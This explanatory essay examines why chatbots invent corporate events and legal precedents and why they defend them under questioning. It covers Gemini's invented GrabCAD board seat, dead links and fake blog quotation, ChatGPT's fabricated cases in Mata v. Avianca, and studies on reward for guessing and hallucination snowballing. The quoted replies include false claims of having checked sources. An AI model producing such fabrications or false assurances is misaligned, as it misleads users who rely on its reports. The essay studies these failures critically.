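# Why language models invent corporate events and stand by them when questioned

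## Two documented fabrications and the terms needed to discuss them

Large language models are programs that generate text, and companies build them into chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. Much of what they write about the world is accurate, but some of it is fabricated. A fabrication is a specific claim that the model states as fact without support from its training text or any document it was given. Researchers commonly call this "hallucination". According to LIMSWiki's *Hallucination (artificial intelligence)*, the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy used the word in 2015 for an incorrect citation link that his language model had generated.

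Fabrications about companies often concern corporate events, which are dated acts such as a merger, joint venture, investment, board appointment or official filing. These fabrications tend to include a date, a sum of money and the names of real people, which makes them look researched. When the user asks for confirmation, the model sometimes adds supporting detail instead of withdrawing the claim. In two cases, enough of the transcript survives to follow this step by step. One concerns a board seat, and the other, which is older, concerns court judgments. A federal judge took sworn testimony about the older case.

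### A board seat at GrabCAD

In June 2025 Brad Feld, an investor with the venture capital firm Foundry, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, then the newest Gemini model, which investments he, Warren Katz and Will Herman had made together, on what dates, and how the companies had done. Gemini replied that it had exhausted its search capabilities and could not confirm a single company in which all three had invested. This was wrong, since by Feld's account there were many, including Harmonix, which Gemini had just named as a company that two of them shared. Still, the reply invented no event and was close to an abstention, which is a reply of "I don't know" in place of an answer.

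Feld then asked for companies that two of the three had backed, got a short list with obvious gaps, and suggested that Gemini look more closely at board seats. Gemini eventually named GrabCAD, a company serving mechanical engineers, as one where Feld and Katz had both been involved. Feld summarises these middle turns, so his post does not show where the claim that he sat on GrabCAD's board first appeared. He had held an indirect stake in GrabCAD through the startup accelerator Techstars, and he had sat on the board of MakerBot, which he describes as GrabCAD's acquirer, but he had never sat on GrabCAD's own board.

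He then asked whether Gemini was sure. This is a follow-up question, meaning a later question in the same conversation about a claim the model has already made. The reply began with a yes and added that Foundry had supposedly co-led a $1.1 million Series A funding round in May 2011. It cited a TechCrunch article of 25 May 2011, with a sentence in quotation marks, and a post titled "Our Investment In GrabCAD" on Feld's own blog. It also cited Feld's usual practice of taking a board seat when Foundry leads an early round. Foundry did not lead the round, though Feld remarks that he wishes it had.

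Feld asked Gemini for a link to the blog post and got one. He asked whether Gemini had made the link up. Gemini answered that it had not and that the link was genuine, wrote out the full address, and gave him a search query for finding the post himself. The address led to a 404 error, the standard response when a website does not have the requested page. Feld uploaded a screenshot of the error. Gemini supplied a new address, which also failed, and this continued until Gemini replied that it had failed three times and would stop trying.

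That reply is the oddest in the exchange. After a long apology, it suggested that the website had removed the post or made it unreachable by search engines, and offered to supply the content "directly from my training data". It then gave a title, an author, a date, a summary that praised GrabCAD's founder, and a quotation, which Feld never wrote, announcing that he had joined the board. Anyone could test the earlier links and find them dead, but almost nobody except Feld could check the quotation.

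Gemini did not withdraw the claim when he sent a screenshot of the error page. It did so only after his next message, in which he wrote that there was no evidence of any of this on the web, that he thought Gemini was making it up, and that he was Brad Feld and had never served on GrabCAD's board. Gemini then described the quotation as a fabrication and the board seat as an error. His message combined an accusation, a report of a failed search and a statement of identity, so one conversation is not enough to tell which of them prompted the withdrawal.

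According to the retraction, Gemini's earlier replies had probably misread articles about the funding round and assumed that the lead investor had joined the board, as lead investors commonly do. This explanation may be right, but it came from the same process as the blog post, so a reader has no more reason to trust it. The retraction also never explicitly withdrew the claim that Foundry had co-led the round. Feld calls the episode lying, but "fabrication" is the safer word because it leaves open whether there was anything like intent behind the text.

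### Mata v. Avianca

Two years earlier, a New York lawyer had gone through much the same sequence, but without knowing the answer in advance. His client, Roberto Mata, was suing the airline Avianca over an injury from a metal serving cart on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca asked the federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the suit, arguing that it was filed after the two-year limit in the Montreal Convention, the treaty on international air travel. The lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted precedents showing that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused this limit. His firm's research database gave him little access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT. The best account of what followed is *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* by the judge, P. Kevin Castel (2023), who had the chat history.

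Schwartz's first prompt told ChatGPT to argue that bankruptcy pauses the time limit. ChatGPT described the law in general terms, agreed with the proposition and cited no cases. He then asked it to "provide case law in support", and later to show him specific holdings and more cases. Judge Castel wrote that "the chatbot complied by making them up". In the research prompts quoted in the opinion, Schwartz never asked whether any such cases existed. According to a rough transcription of the hearing reproduced in Techdirt's *The Sanctions Hearing For ChatGPT Using Lawyers… Did Not Go Well*, Castel asked Schwartz whether he had wanted to know what the law was, or only wanted a case to support him.

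The brief went to the court on 1 March 2023. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers wrote that they could not find most of the cases in it, and in April Castel ordered the other side to produce copies. Schwartz asked ChatGPT for them. In his sworn declaration, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer Explains How He Used ChatGPT to Produce Filing*, he said he had also asked for the actual opinions during his research. Each time, he received what ChatGPT labelled a "brief excerpt", which contained a case caption, legal analysis and further citations. He thought the program had picked out the relevant passages. Six such texts went to the court as attachments to an affidavit. In *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) noted that five of the attachments were scanned screenshots of ChatGPT, with a button from its interface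 still visible.

The invented judgments looked real. The main one, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", had a docket number, a page reference in the official series of reports and a panel of three real judges, one of whom sits on a different court. But Castel found that the text was gibberish. It begins as a suit by Susan Varghese over the death of George Varghese, then describes Anish Varghese, whom the airline had refused to board on an overbooked flight. His bankruptcy falls under one chapter of the bankruptcy code and later, without explanation, under another. The docket number belonged to another case, and the clerk of the court that had supposedly issued the judgment confirmed that no party of that name had appeared there since electronic filing began in 2010. Another invented judgment, "Petersen v. Iran Air", cites itself as a precedent.

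A third, "Miller v. United Airlines", includes a corporate event. The text discusses the real 1991 crash of United Airlines Flight 585, then refers to a bankruptcy petition that United supposedly filed on 4 December 1992. Castel could find no public record of a United bankruptcy around that time, though the airline did file for bankruptcy ten years later. As with Feld and MakerBot, the false event resembles a real one.

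Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether Varghese was a real case, and it said yes. Slashdot reproduces the replies from the screenshots he gave the court. When he asked for its source, ChatGPT apologised for earlier confusion and said that "upon double-checking" it had found that the case "does indeed exist" in the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. When he asked whether the other cases were fake, it said they were real and were in the same databases. Willison objects that ChatGPT had not double-checked anything and had no way to. He thinks it wrote this because people who are asked whether they are sure often reply that they have checked.

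Schwartz gave differing accounts of when he asked these questions. His first affidavit suggested that ChatGPT's assurances had misled him before he filed. His later declaration said he asked after 4 May, when the court had already called the cases bogus and he suspected they were. Castel treated the shifting accounts as evidence of bad faith. The case is therefore good evidence of what ChatGPT wrote when someone questioned its fabrication, but it does little to show that the answer deceived anyone. Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

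Courts continue to receive citations to sources that don't exist. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Thick on Words but Thin on Substance* (2026) describes a lawyer in Flycatcher Corp. v. Affable Avenue who acknowledged filing citations that "did not exist" and could not coherently explain where he got them. The court raised AI as one of several possible sources.

### What the model has to work with

Schwartz told the court that he had thought ChatGPT was "a super search engine", according to Weiser and Schweber's report on the hearing, *The ChatGPT Lawyer Explains Himself* (2023). Others may well share this assumption. *New sources of inaccuracy* warns that people can rely on AI-generated text as if it came from a traditional information source. A search engine returns existing documents, good or bad, while a language model on its own generates new text.

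A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually with some randomness that favours likelier tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If the tokens so far are x₁ to xₜ₋₁, the model computes P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), and the probability of a whole reply is the product of these terms. The probabilities at each step add up to one, so some token always comes next. After "he joined the board in May", a year is the natural continuation, and the model produces one whether or not the training text contained any such appointment. A model can also write that it does not know, but those words are chosen by the same process, according to their probability.

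The randomness explains why a fabrication may not repeat. In May 2023 Willison asked ChatGPT several times for a complete summary of the Varghese case. Sometimes it produced a realistic fake, and sometimes it apologized and said it could find no information about the case.

A model's context is the text it processes at each step. It includes the user's messages, any documents or search results the software has added, and the model's own earlier replies. When Feld asked for a link, Gemini's context already contained its statement that the blog post existed, with a title and a date. A fresh session, meaning a new conversation that includes none of the earlier exchange, would have started without that statement.

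What a model learned before the conversation is stored differently, in internal numbers called weights. During training, software runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights so that the token that came next becomes a little more probable. Every document changes the same set of weights, and training does not record which page a fact came from, so the finished model has no list of sources to consult. It can still reproduce passages and web addresses that occurred often enough in its training text, which is why many of its citations are correct. But it responds to a request for a source the same way it responds to any other request, by generating the kind of text that usually follows. Gemini offered to quote the post from its training data, but a model cannot look up a document in its weights.

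Search partly changes this, because a chatbot that runs a web search gets real pages in its context and can point to them. Gemini's first reply to Feld mentioned its search capabilities, but his post does not show which pages, if any, it retrieved.

A model's training text also ends at some date, called its training cutoff. This matters for corporate events because people often ask about recent ones. A model without search has no information about a merger announced after the cutoff, so anything specific it writes about that merger is a guess. The cutoff cannot explain either of the two cases, because GrabCAD's funding round took place in 2011 and the invented judgments carry dates from 1999 to 2019.

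A citation can be false in two ways. In a reference failure, the cited source does not exist or the model has misidentified it. In a content failure, the source exists but does not say what the model attributes to it. Castel found errors of both kinds in the fake Varghese opinion. The opinion cites "Holliday v. Atl. Capital Corp.", which does not exist; the page reference leads to a case about Maxwell House. Looking up the citation exposes this reference failure. The opinion also cites a real decision, In re Rimstat, by its correct name and number to support a point about bankruptcy. That decision is about sanctions for lawyers' misconduct and does not discuss the bankruptcy rule, so someone has to read it to find the error.

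The blog post that Gemini attributed to Feld was a reference failure. The TechCrunch sentence could be either kind of failure, because Feld does not say whether TechCrunch ran an article on the round.

Neither failure shows whether the event took place. A reporter for Nieman Lab, which covers journalism, asked ChatGPT about the accounting fraud at the German payments company Wirecard. ChatGPT correctly credited the Financial Times with the story but gave a link to the newspaper's site that returned an error. The GrabCAD link was also dead, but unlike the Wirecard fraud, the board seat had never existed.

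Legal citations are easier to test than most claims about companies, since a court can confirm that it never issued a judgment. It is less obvious which outside records could have tested the GrabCAD claim. Otherwise the two cases are closely parallel and raise the same questions. Why did the model invent the claim, when Gemini had first reported that it could find nothing? Why did the model stand by the claim when questioned, and even add detail? Researchers have looked for answers in training that rewards guessing, the influence of the model's own earlier text, and training to satisfy the person asking. A third question is how a user other than Brad Feld could have discovered that the claim was false.

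## The view that models fill gaps because guessing is rewarded

A student who cannot answer an exam question often guesses, because a blank earns nothing and a guess might earn a mark. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that language models fabricate for much the same reason. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. The first part of their argument concerns pretraining, the long initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, which produces a base model. The second concerns post-training, which turns the base model into a chatbot, and the tests developers use to compare the results. A peer-reviewed version appeared in Nature as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

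The Nature version opens with an example of a chatbot inventing a fund. When the researchers asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, what PGGB stands for, it said the initials most commonly meant the "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", a closed-end fund traded on the New York Stock Exchange. The name does not fit the initials, and a privately held fund would not normally trade on an exchange. ChatGPT and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek gave other wrong expansions, and none of the three said it did not know.

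### Why facts reported once set a floor

A base model would produce some errors even if its training text contained none. A statistical method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953 helps explain why. The Good–Turing method estimates the probability that the next statement added to a large collection will concern a fact not already in it. The estimate is the share of collected statements whose fact occurs exactly once. If one statement is removed at random, its fact will be missing from the rest of the collection only if that fact occurred exactly once. A new statement from the same source is in almost the same position as the removed one, so it will concern a missing fact about equally often.

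If 20% of the reports of corporate deals in the training text are the only report of their deal, about 20% of further reports from the same kinds of source will concern deals that the training text lacks. Pretraining pushes the model's probabilities towards those of the text, and business news usually includes a price and a date, so the model puts most of its probability on specific prices and dates. For the missing deals, the training text doesn't show which ones are right, so the model spreads that probability over many candidates, almost all of them wrong. Its error rate on deals is therefore about 20% or more.

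Kalai and Vempala proved the first bound of this kind in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). The 2025 paper extends it to questions, and to text in which some answers are "I don't know". Its bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, each a question with a response, and s is the share of those examples whose question is answered exactly once in the training text. m is the smallest number of wrong answers any question has. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance. For a language model, δ compares the total probability the model gives to the responses it rates as likely with how often those responses occur in real text.

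This last term, δ, matters most because it accounts for a model that avoids errors by abstaining. A base model could write "I don't know" for every deal missing from its training text and make no errors there. But the phrase would then appear far more often than it does in business news, and δ would grow by about as much as the errors fell. Pretraining tends to prevent this. If scaling the probabilities of likely responses up or down would improve the model's predictions, training tends to make that change, and δ is zero once no such change helps. The paper reprints an OpenAI chart of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the base model's confidence matches its accuracy well. The match is worse after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards some replies over others.

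The size of the other two terms depends on the setting. If a deal could have happened on any day of a known year, there are 364 wrong dates, and the 2/m term lowers the floor by about half a percentage point. With a million training examples, the next term lowers it by almost 12 more points, so a 20% share of one-off reports guarantees a minimum error rate of only about 8%. With a hundred million examples, the minimum is about 18%.

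When the bound is applied to deals, the share s counts reports rather than deals, although the paper's own illustration refers loosely to 20% of birthday "facts". If twenty deals have one report each and eighty have ten, the twenty one-off reports are only 2.4% of the 820 reports. The resulting floor is low because it applies to questions asked in the same proportions as they come up in the text, where famous mergers appear repeatedly. Someone who asks mainly about small transactions would get far more errors than that.

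The proof also assumes that the right answer to each question is random and unrelated to the others. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, a 2026 paper that builds on the bound, separates arbitrary facts, which a model has to learn from observation, from systematic ones, which follow from rules. Corporate deals involve both. The exact date of a joint venture is close to arbitrary, but the choice of partner is partly predictable, since carmakers often form joint ventures with battery makers. Such patterns raise the chance that a guess is right, but they also make wrong guesses harder to spot.

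A larger difficulty is that the bound covers wrong answers to questions that have an answer. Whether two companies formed a joint venture is a yes-or-no question with one wrong answer, so m is 1, 2/m is 2, and the floor drops below zero. The 2025 theorem therefore fits a wrong price for a real deal better than it fits an invented deal. The 2023 version comes closer to covering invented deals because it concerns statements that a model generates without being asked a question. Business news constantly reports deals that no earlier text mentions. A base model that matches such news has to generate new deals at a similar rate, and it has no way to pick the ones that happened. This extension to invented deals is a short inference from the theorem.

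In a talk with the same title as the paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical". The best evidence for its first part comes from simulations. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) varied the share of facts that occurred only once in the training data and found that the rate of false statements rose from near zero, roughly in line with that share. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, made the models less well calibrated and in some cases halved the false statements. Both results are what one would expect from the theorem, though the data sets were tiny compared with those used to train a commercial model.

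### How right-or-wrong grading favours a guess

None of this forces a finished chatbot to fabricate. Kalai and colleagues note that anyone could build a system that never fabricates by giving it a database of answers and a calculator and having it reply "I don't know" to everything else. Post-training could move a base model partway toward this. The second part of their argument addresses why post-training has not moved models further.

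Suppose a user asks in what year two companies formed a joint venture, and the model's best guess has a 30% chance of being right. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Under that scoring, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns 0. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right would score higher on average than abstaining, because a wrong answer loses no points.

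The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is a penalty. A wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is the level of confidence below which the model should abstain, and the instructions to each question state the rule. A guess with probability p of being right then earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) on average. This simplifies to (p − t)/(1 − t), which is positive only when p is greater than t. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points and the guess about the joint venture earns 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2, and the Nature version corrects it.)

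The researchers checked ten widely used tests of language models, covering mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies on a ten-point scale, and under its instructions an honest abstention may still score lower than a decent reply that contains fabrications. Such scoring can rank a model that guesses above one that abstains. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question, and more than three quarters of its answers were wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors.

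It is harder to show that this kind of grading caused the models' behaviour. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, acknowledges that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The proposed indirect cause is that developers choose their data, designs and training methods partly by looking at these scores, and so tend to keep methods that produce good guessers. Some more direct evidence comes from *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), which cites a warning by Song and colleagues that reinforcement learning can make models less likely to refuse questions that have no answer. But Kalai and colleagues themselves list several post-training methods that have reduced fabrication. Post-training can evidently increase or reduce fabrication, and the scoring rule alone does not show which effect is stronger in a given model.

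The experiment in the Nature version is relevant here, although it was designed to test whether grading would encourage a developer to adopt a simple safeguard. With this safeguard, the model answers each question twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The researchers gave the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four leading models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard cut errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who judged models by accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved the score at every penalty they tried, including zero.

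The results without the safeguard fit the theory less well. The models did abstain more when the stated penalty was higher. But when a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. A good test-taker who knew the rules would have abstained more often. Either the habit of guessing persists after the reward for it has gone, or the models overestimate their chances of being right. In the second case, changing the reward when the question is asked would not fix the problem. Training under the new rule might, but the experiment did not train the models further.

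Web search does not remove the incentive to guess either. It gives a model better material to answer from, but when the search doesn't find the answer, ordinary grading still favours guessing over leaving a blank. Gemini's first reply to Feld, that it could not confirm any shared investment, would have earned no credit on most of the ten tests.

### How familiar names switch off a refusal

Chatbots sometimes decline to answer, so something inside them must separate the questions they answer from the ones they decline. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found part of this mechanism in *Do I Know This Entity?*. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got everything wrong. They then searched the models' internal activity with sparse autoencoders,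 which break it down into many components, few of which are active at once. Some components were active almost only on known items and others almost only on unknown ones, whatever the type of item. For example, one "known" component responded to the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and an "unknown" one responded to a made-up Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine".

The researchers then altered these components to see whether they affected behaviour. When they amplified the "unknown" component in the smaller Gemma model, the model refused to answer almost all of a hundred questions about unknown items. With the same change, it even declined to answer a question about a famous basketball player. When they removed the component from the model's weights, refusals fell sharply. Amplifying the "known" component lowered the refusal rate only slightly, though in one example it led the model to make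 up facts about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown, whom it had otherwise declined to discuss. A larger Gemma model and Meta's Llama 3.1 showed the same pattern less strongly.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. It examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024. When given the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without chat formatting, the model continued with pickleball. As a chatbot, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of such a sports figure. In chat format, a group of internal features that favour "can't answer" seems to be active by default, whatever the user asks. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates other features, which suppress the first group and allow the model to answer.

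The team tested this by activating the features for known answers in the Batkin question, which made the model name an apparently random sport, including chess. When they weakened the same features in the Jordan question, its replies sometimes suggested uncertainty. Other interventions failed, including activating the features for unfamiliar names to make the model refuse to answer about Jordan. The successful interventions required changes that were large compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. Their method gives a satisfying picture for about a quarter of the questions they try.

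The study's most useful example for corporate events is about authorship. Asked to name a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, the model answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. Asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study, it replied that it could not confidently name one. For Karpathy, several of the features for known names and answers were weakly active and held back the refusal. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model refused. So recognising Karpathy's name seems to have been enough to produce an answer, even though the model lacked the fact it was asked for.

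*Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a follow-up on the EA Forum, reports a similar mismatch. In Arabic, the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and steering its recognition features still worked on this false answer. At least in this small model, recognizing an entity is separate from recalling facts about it correctly.

An invented corporate event may come about in the same way as the Karpathy answer. Suppose a user asks about a joint venture between two large companies that never formed one. Both names are familiar, so each should help to suppress the default refusal, and the experiments above found no component that responds to the missing link between them. With the refusal suppressed, the model fills in details that joint ventures usually have, such as a date, an ownership split and perhaps a named chief executive. This is an inference, because Ferrando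 and colleagues tested players, films, songs and cities, and the Anthropic examples concern athletes and authors. Neither tested a pair of companies.

The effect may not grow steadily with fame. If two of the world's largest companies had merged, the training text would mention it thousands of times, and a model could in principle detect the absence of such mentions. A real minority stake, regional joint venture or seat on a start-up's board would be mentioned far less often. The inference is therefore most plausible for famous names and minor events. Feld's supposed seat on GrabCAD's board fits fairly well, at least if a well-known investor counts as a famous name. A simple test would be to ask a model about minor deals that never happened, some between famous companies and others between obscure ones. If its answers depend on recognizing the names, it should fabricate more often about the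 famous pairs.

*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) supports the general link between familiarity and answering, but also shows that it is not universal. It asked a panel of models for biographies of people in groups that ranged from unknown to universally known. Refusals were common for the obscure groups and close to zero for the famous ones. But while some models often refused, others never did and produced a confident biography for anyone. Because those models never refused, their answers cannot be explained by a familiar name switching off a refusal.

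### Obscure deals and invented ones

If familiarity matters, how a model treats a fabricated deal should depend on whether the deal looks to it like a real event with little coverage or like plain nonsense. Fan and colleagues ran a separate test of 350 short questions that touches on this. In art and research, they compared real but obscure items with ones they had made up. The real items were works by lesser-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than fifty citations, and the invented ones were artworks and paper titles. Questions about both followed the same templates, asking for things like an artwork's dimensions or a paper's authors. The remaining questions, on geography, history and science, concerned facts that were either extremely obscure or made up, and they do not allow this comparison.

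Models abstained more often on the invented items and gave wrong answers more often on the obscure real ones, although a complete fiction might seem easier to get a model to accept. Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented title leaves no consistent trace in a model's training, whereas an obscure real work leaves a few, enough to make an answer seem possible but too few to get it right. They connect this to Kalai and colleagues' argument, since even a small chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile under ordinary grading.

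An invented deal between real companies falls somewhere between the made-up artworks and the obscure real items. As with the made-up artworks, no text describes it, but its names are real, and the training text may contain thousands of pages about each company. One of the made-up artworks was "Fragments of the Lost Meridian" by Aisha K. Belmonte. The artist did not exist either, so there was no familiar name to make a model less likely to refuse. An invented deal does include familiar names, so it probably resembles the obscure real items more closely. If so, the relatively good results on invented items offer little reassurance to someone asking about companies. Fan and colleagues do not describe testing a real artist with an invented work, which would settle the question.

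*PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models on concepts that do not exist, reports that they respond to these much as they do to rare real ones. This is hard to reconcile with the gap that Fan and colleagues found, but the two results may still be compatible. Models that do badly on one kind of item may also do badly on the other, even if one kind is harder for all of them. Concepts also differ from artworks, because a made-up technical term often consists of real parts that suggest a meaning. If *PhantomBench* is right, however, it matters less whether an invented deal resembles a non-existent item or a rare real one, because a model would be unreliable on both.

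In the short test, extra reasoning before the answer affected models differently. The version of GPT-5.2 that reasons first abstained much more than the version that doesn't, especially on obscure items. The DeepSeek models abstained less when they reasoned first.

### How often recent models get details wrong

The main part of HalluHard measures how often models hallucinate in longer conversations where they must cite sources for their factual claims. A second model with web access checks the sources. A claim fails if its source does not exist or does not support it, the two kinds of citation failure described earlier. For programming, the second model checks whole replies for problems such as non-existent software packages. The table gives the percentage of failures for some of the strongest models of late 2025, averaged over three rounds of questions.

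| Model | Legal cases | Research | Medical guidelines | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 |
| The same, with web search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 |
| The same, with web search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0 | 84.1 | 85.9 | 31.7 |

These numbers are high partly because the researchers chose difficult questions and partly because the check is strict. A claim fails if any part of it lacks support, so a small misstatement of a real paper counts the same as a citation of a paper that doesn't exist. Citing a nonexistent paper is the rarer error, and the more relevant one to invented events. On research questions, 38.6% of the claims Claude Opus 4.5 made without search had a false reference, compared with 7.0% with search. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning, the rate fell from 28.1%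 without search to 6.4% with it.

HalluHard has no business questions, so none of these percentages is an error rate for corporate events. Legal cases are perhaps the closest equivalent to company filings, because an official body keeps both kinds of record and each document has a number and a date. It is discouraging, then, that GPT-5.2's error rate on legal cases was slightly higher with search than without it. Models should do better on major transactions by large listed companies, which get far more coverage than a paper with ten citations. The research column may be a better guide for small private deals that a database records but few newspapers mention.

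### Why a guess should not last

The incentive argument explains well why a model invents a board seat or a merger, but it explains much less about why the model then stood by its claim and added to it in the two documented cases.

Kalai and colleagues asked a DeepSeek model for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. When a model guesses with nothing to go on, each attempt draws a new date from a wide spread of candidates. If Gemini had simply guessed again whenever Feld questioned the board seat, its answer should have changed in the same way, to another company or investor, or back to its original admission that it could find nothing. Instead, it kept to GrabCAD for several replies and produced a funding round, a blog post and a quotation to go with it.

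The scoring argument can explain a little of this. Under ordinary grading, a model that withdraws its answer gives up any chance of a point, so a second guess is better than a retraction. But the argument doesn't explain why the second guess would match the first, and neither does the entity-recognition work. The names in Feld's follow-up question were as familiar as before, which might have continued to suppress a refusal, but familiarity alone does not favour one false claim over another. The birthday attempts were separate, whereas Gemini's later replies to Feld were generated with its earlier ones still in the context.

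## The view that models stay bound to what they have already written

After Gemini wrote that Feld sat on GrabCAD's board, it became more likely to continue with a funding round that would explain the seat. The original claim may have been a guess, but it helped shape every later reply.

If this view is right, a model should sometimes defend a claim it would not make again in a fresh session. It should also support the claim with details it rejects when asked about them separately. Researchers have found both effects, though mostly with quiz questions and arithmetic.

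### Wrong answers that lead to false reasons

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, put 1,500 yes-or-no questions to GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model. A third of the questions asked whether a number was prime, which it always was. Another third listed twelve one-way flights and asked whether they connected two cities, which they never did. The rest asked whether any US senator had both represented a certain state and attended a certain college. The researchers removed the combinations that fitted a real senator, so the right answer was always no. To support a wrong answer to any of these questions, a model would need a specific false claim, such as a factorisation or a senator's name.

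Both models began with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time and explained their answers afterwards. A model does only a limited amount of computation for each token, and theoretical work suggests this is too little to test a large number for primality or to trace a route through a list of flights. The first word is therefore often a guess. Once GPT-4 had written that 9677 was not prime, the natural next step was to give its factors, and it wrongly gave them as 13 × 745.

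GPT-4 answered 83% of the questions incorrectly and ChatGPT 60%. The researchers then asked each model, in a new session, about each false claim from its own explanations, for example whether the number was divisible by 13. GPT-4 rejected 87% of its false claims and ChatGPT 67%. (The ChatGPT figure may be slightly too high, because the paper's count for senators, 98 out of 153, does not match its percentage, 68.6.) Zhang and colleagues call this hallucination snowballing, in which a model commits to a mistake and then makes further mistakes that it would otherwise avoid.

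The averages combine very different results. ChatGPT rejected 97% of its invented flights, which it could check against the list in the prompt, but only 37% of its false factorisations. The paper doesn't report how often the models rejected true factorisations. A model that answered no to most divisibility questions would appear to detect its errors well.

The senator questions are the closest to corporate events, since they are about a link that never existed between a real person and a real institution. GPT-4 wrongly answered yes to 87% of them. When asked about New Hampshire and the University of Pennsylvania, it named John P. Hale, a real New Hampshire senator. It correctly wrote that he had graduated from Bowdoin College, then added that he attended the University of Pennsylvania's law school. In a new session, it answered that Hale's alma mater was Bowdoin and not Pennsylvania. The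 invented law school attendance reconciled his Bowdoin degree with the wrong answer, much as the invented funding round gave Feld a reason to be on GrabCAD's board.

GPT-4 still failed to reject about a quarter of its false claims about senators when its earlier answers were removed. In one case it confirmed that Willis Smith of North Carolina had attended Dartmouth, which he never did, and supplied a graduation year. Zhang and colleagues do not count these cases as snowballing, because the errors did not depend on the earlier answers. Some false claims evidently come from what the model has learned.

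With "Let's think step by step" added to the questions, both models answered every senator question correctly, and the average error rate fell to about 4% for GPT-4 and 9% for ChatGPT. Many current chatbots reason before they answer, so this kind of snowballing is probably less common now. But the prompt did not eliminate it. GPT-4's remaining errors usually began with a false step in its reasoning, and it rejected about 95% of these errors when asked about them separately. Reasoning first also cannot prevent a commitment that is already in the context. Gemini had already written that Feld was on the board when he asked whether it was sure.

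Zhang and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in training. A model learns to continue text written by people, but in use it has to continue its own text, including its errors. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) describes the effect as one of association, in which repeated wrong answers in the context strengthen the link to the false outcome. That account would apply to any text in the context, whoever wrote it. Neither paper tests this, and the snowballing experiment covered only single replies, so it cannot show what a model does when someone later questions its answer.

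### What changes when the earlier answer is visible

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) studied this second stage in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*. The team, mostly from Google DeepMind, used Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small model that Google released openly. They asked it to choose between two options for a city's latitude. In a second prompt, they gave it advice, supposedly from another model, and asked it to keep or change its answer.

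In the second prompt, the researchers either kept Gemma's earlier answer or replaced it with "xx". The advice agreed with that answer, disagreed with it, or was "xx", which the researchers call neutral advice. The prompt also gave the adviser's accuracy, from 50% to 100% in steps of ten. No adviser existed, so the researchers could freely choose its answers and accuracy. Gemma received 2,000 questions in each of the 36 combinations. This experiment would not work on people, because nobody can make a person forget an answer on demand.

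Averaged across all three kinds of advice, Gemma changed its initial answer in 32.5% of cases when that answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. The comparison is clearest with neutral advice, which adds no information. In that condition, Gemma never changed its answer when it was visible, whatever its initial confidence, while the averages imply that it changed about 12% of the time when the answer was hidden.

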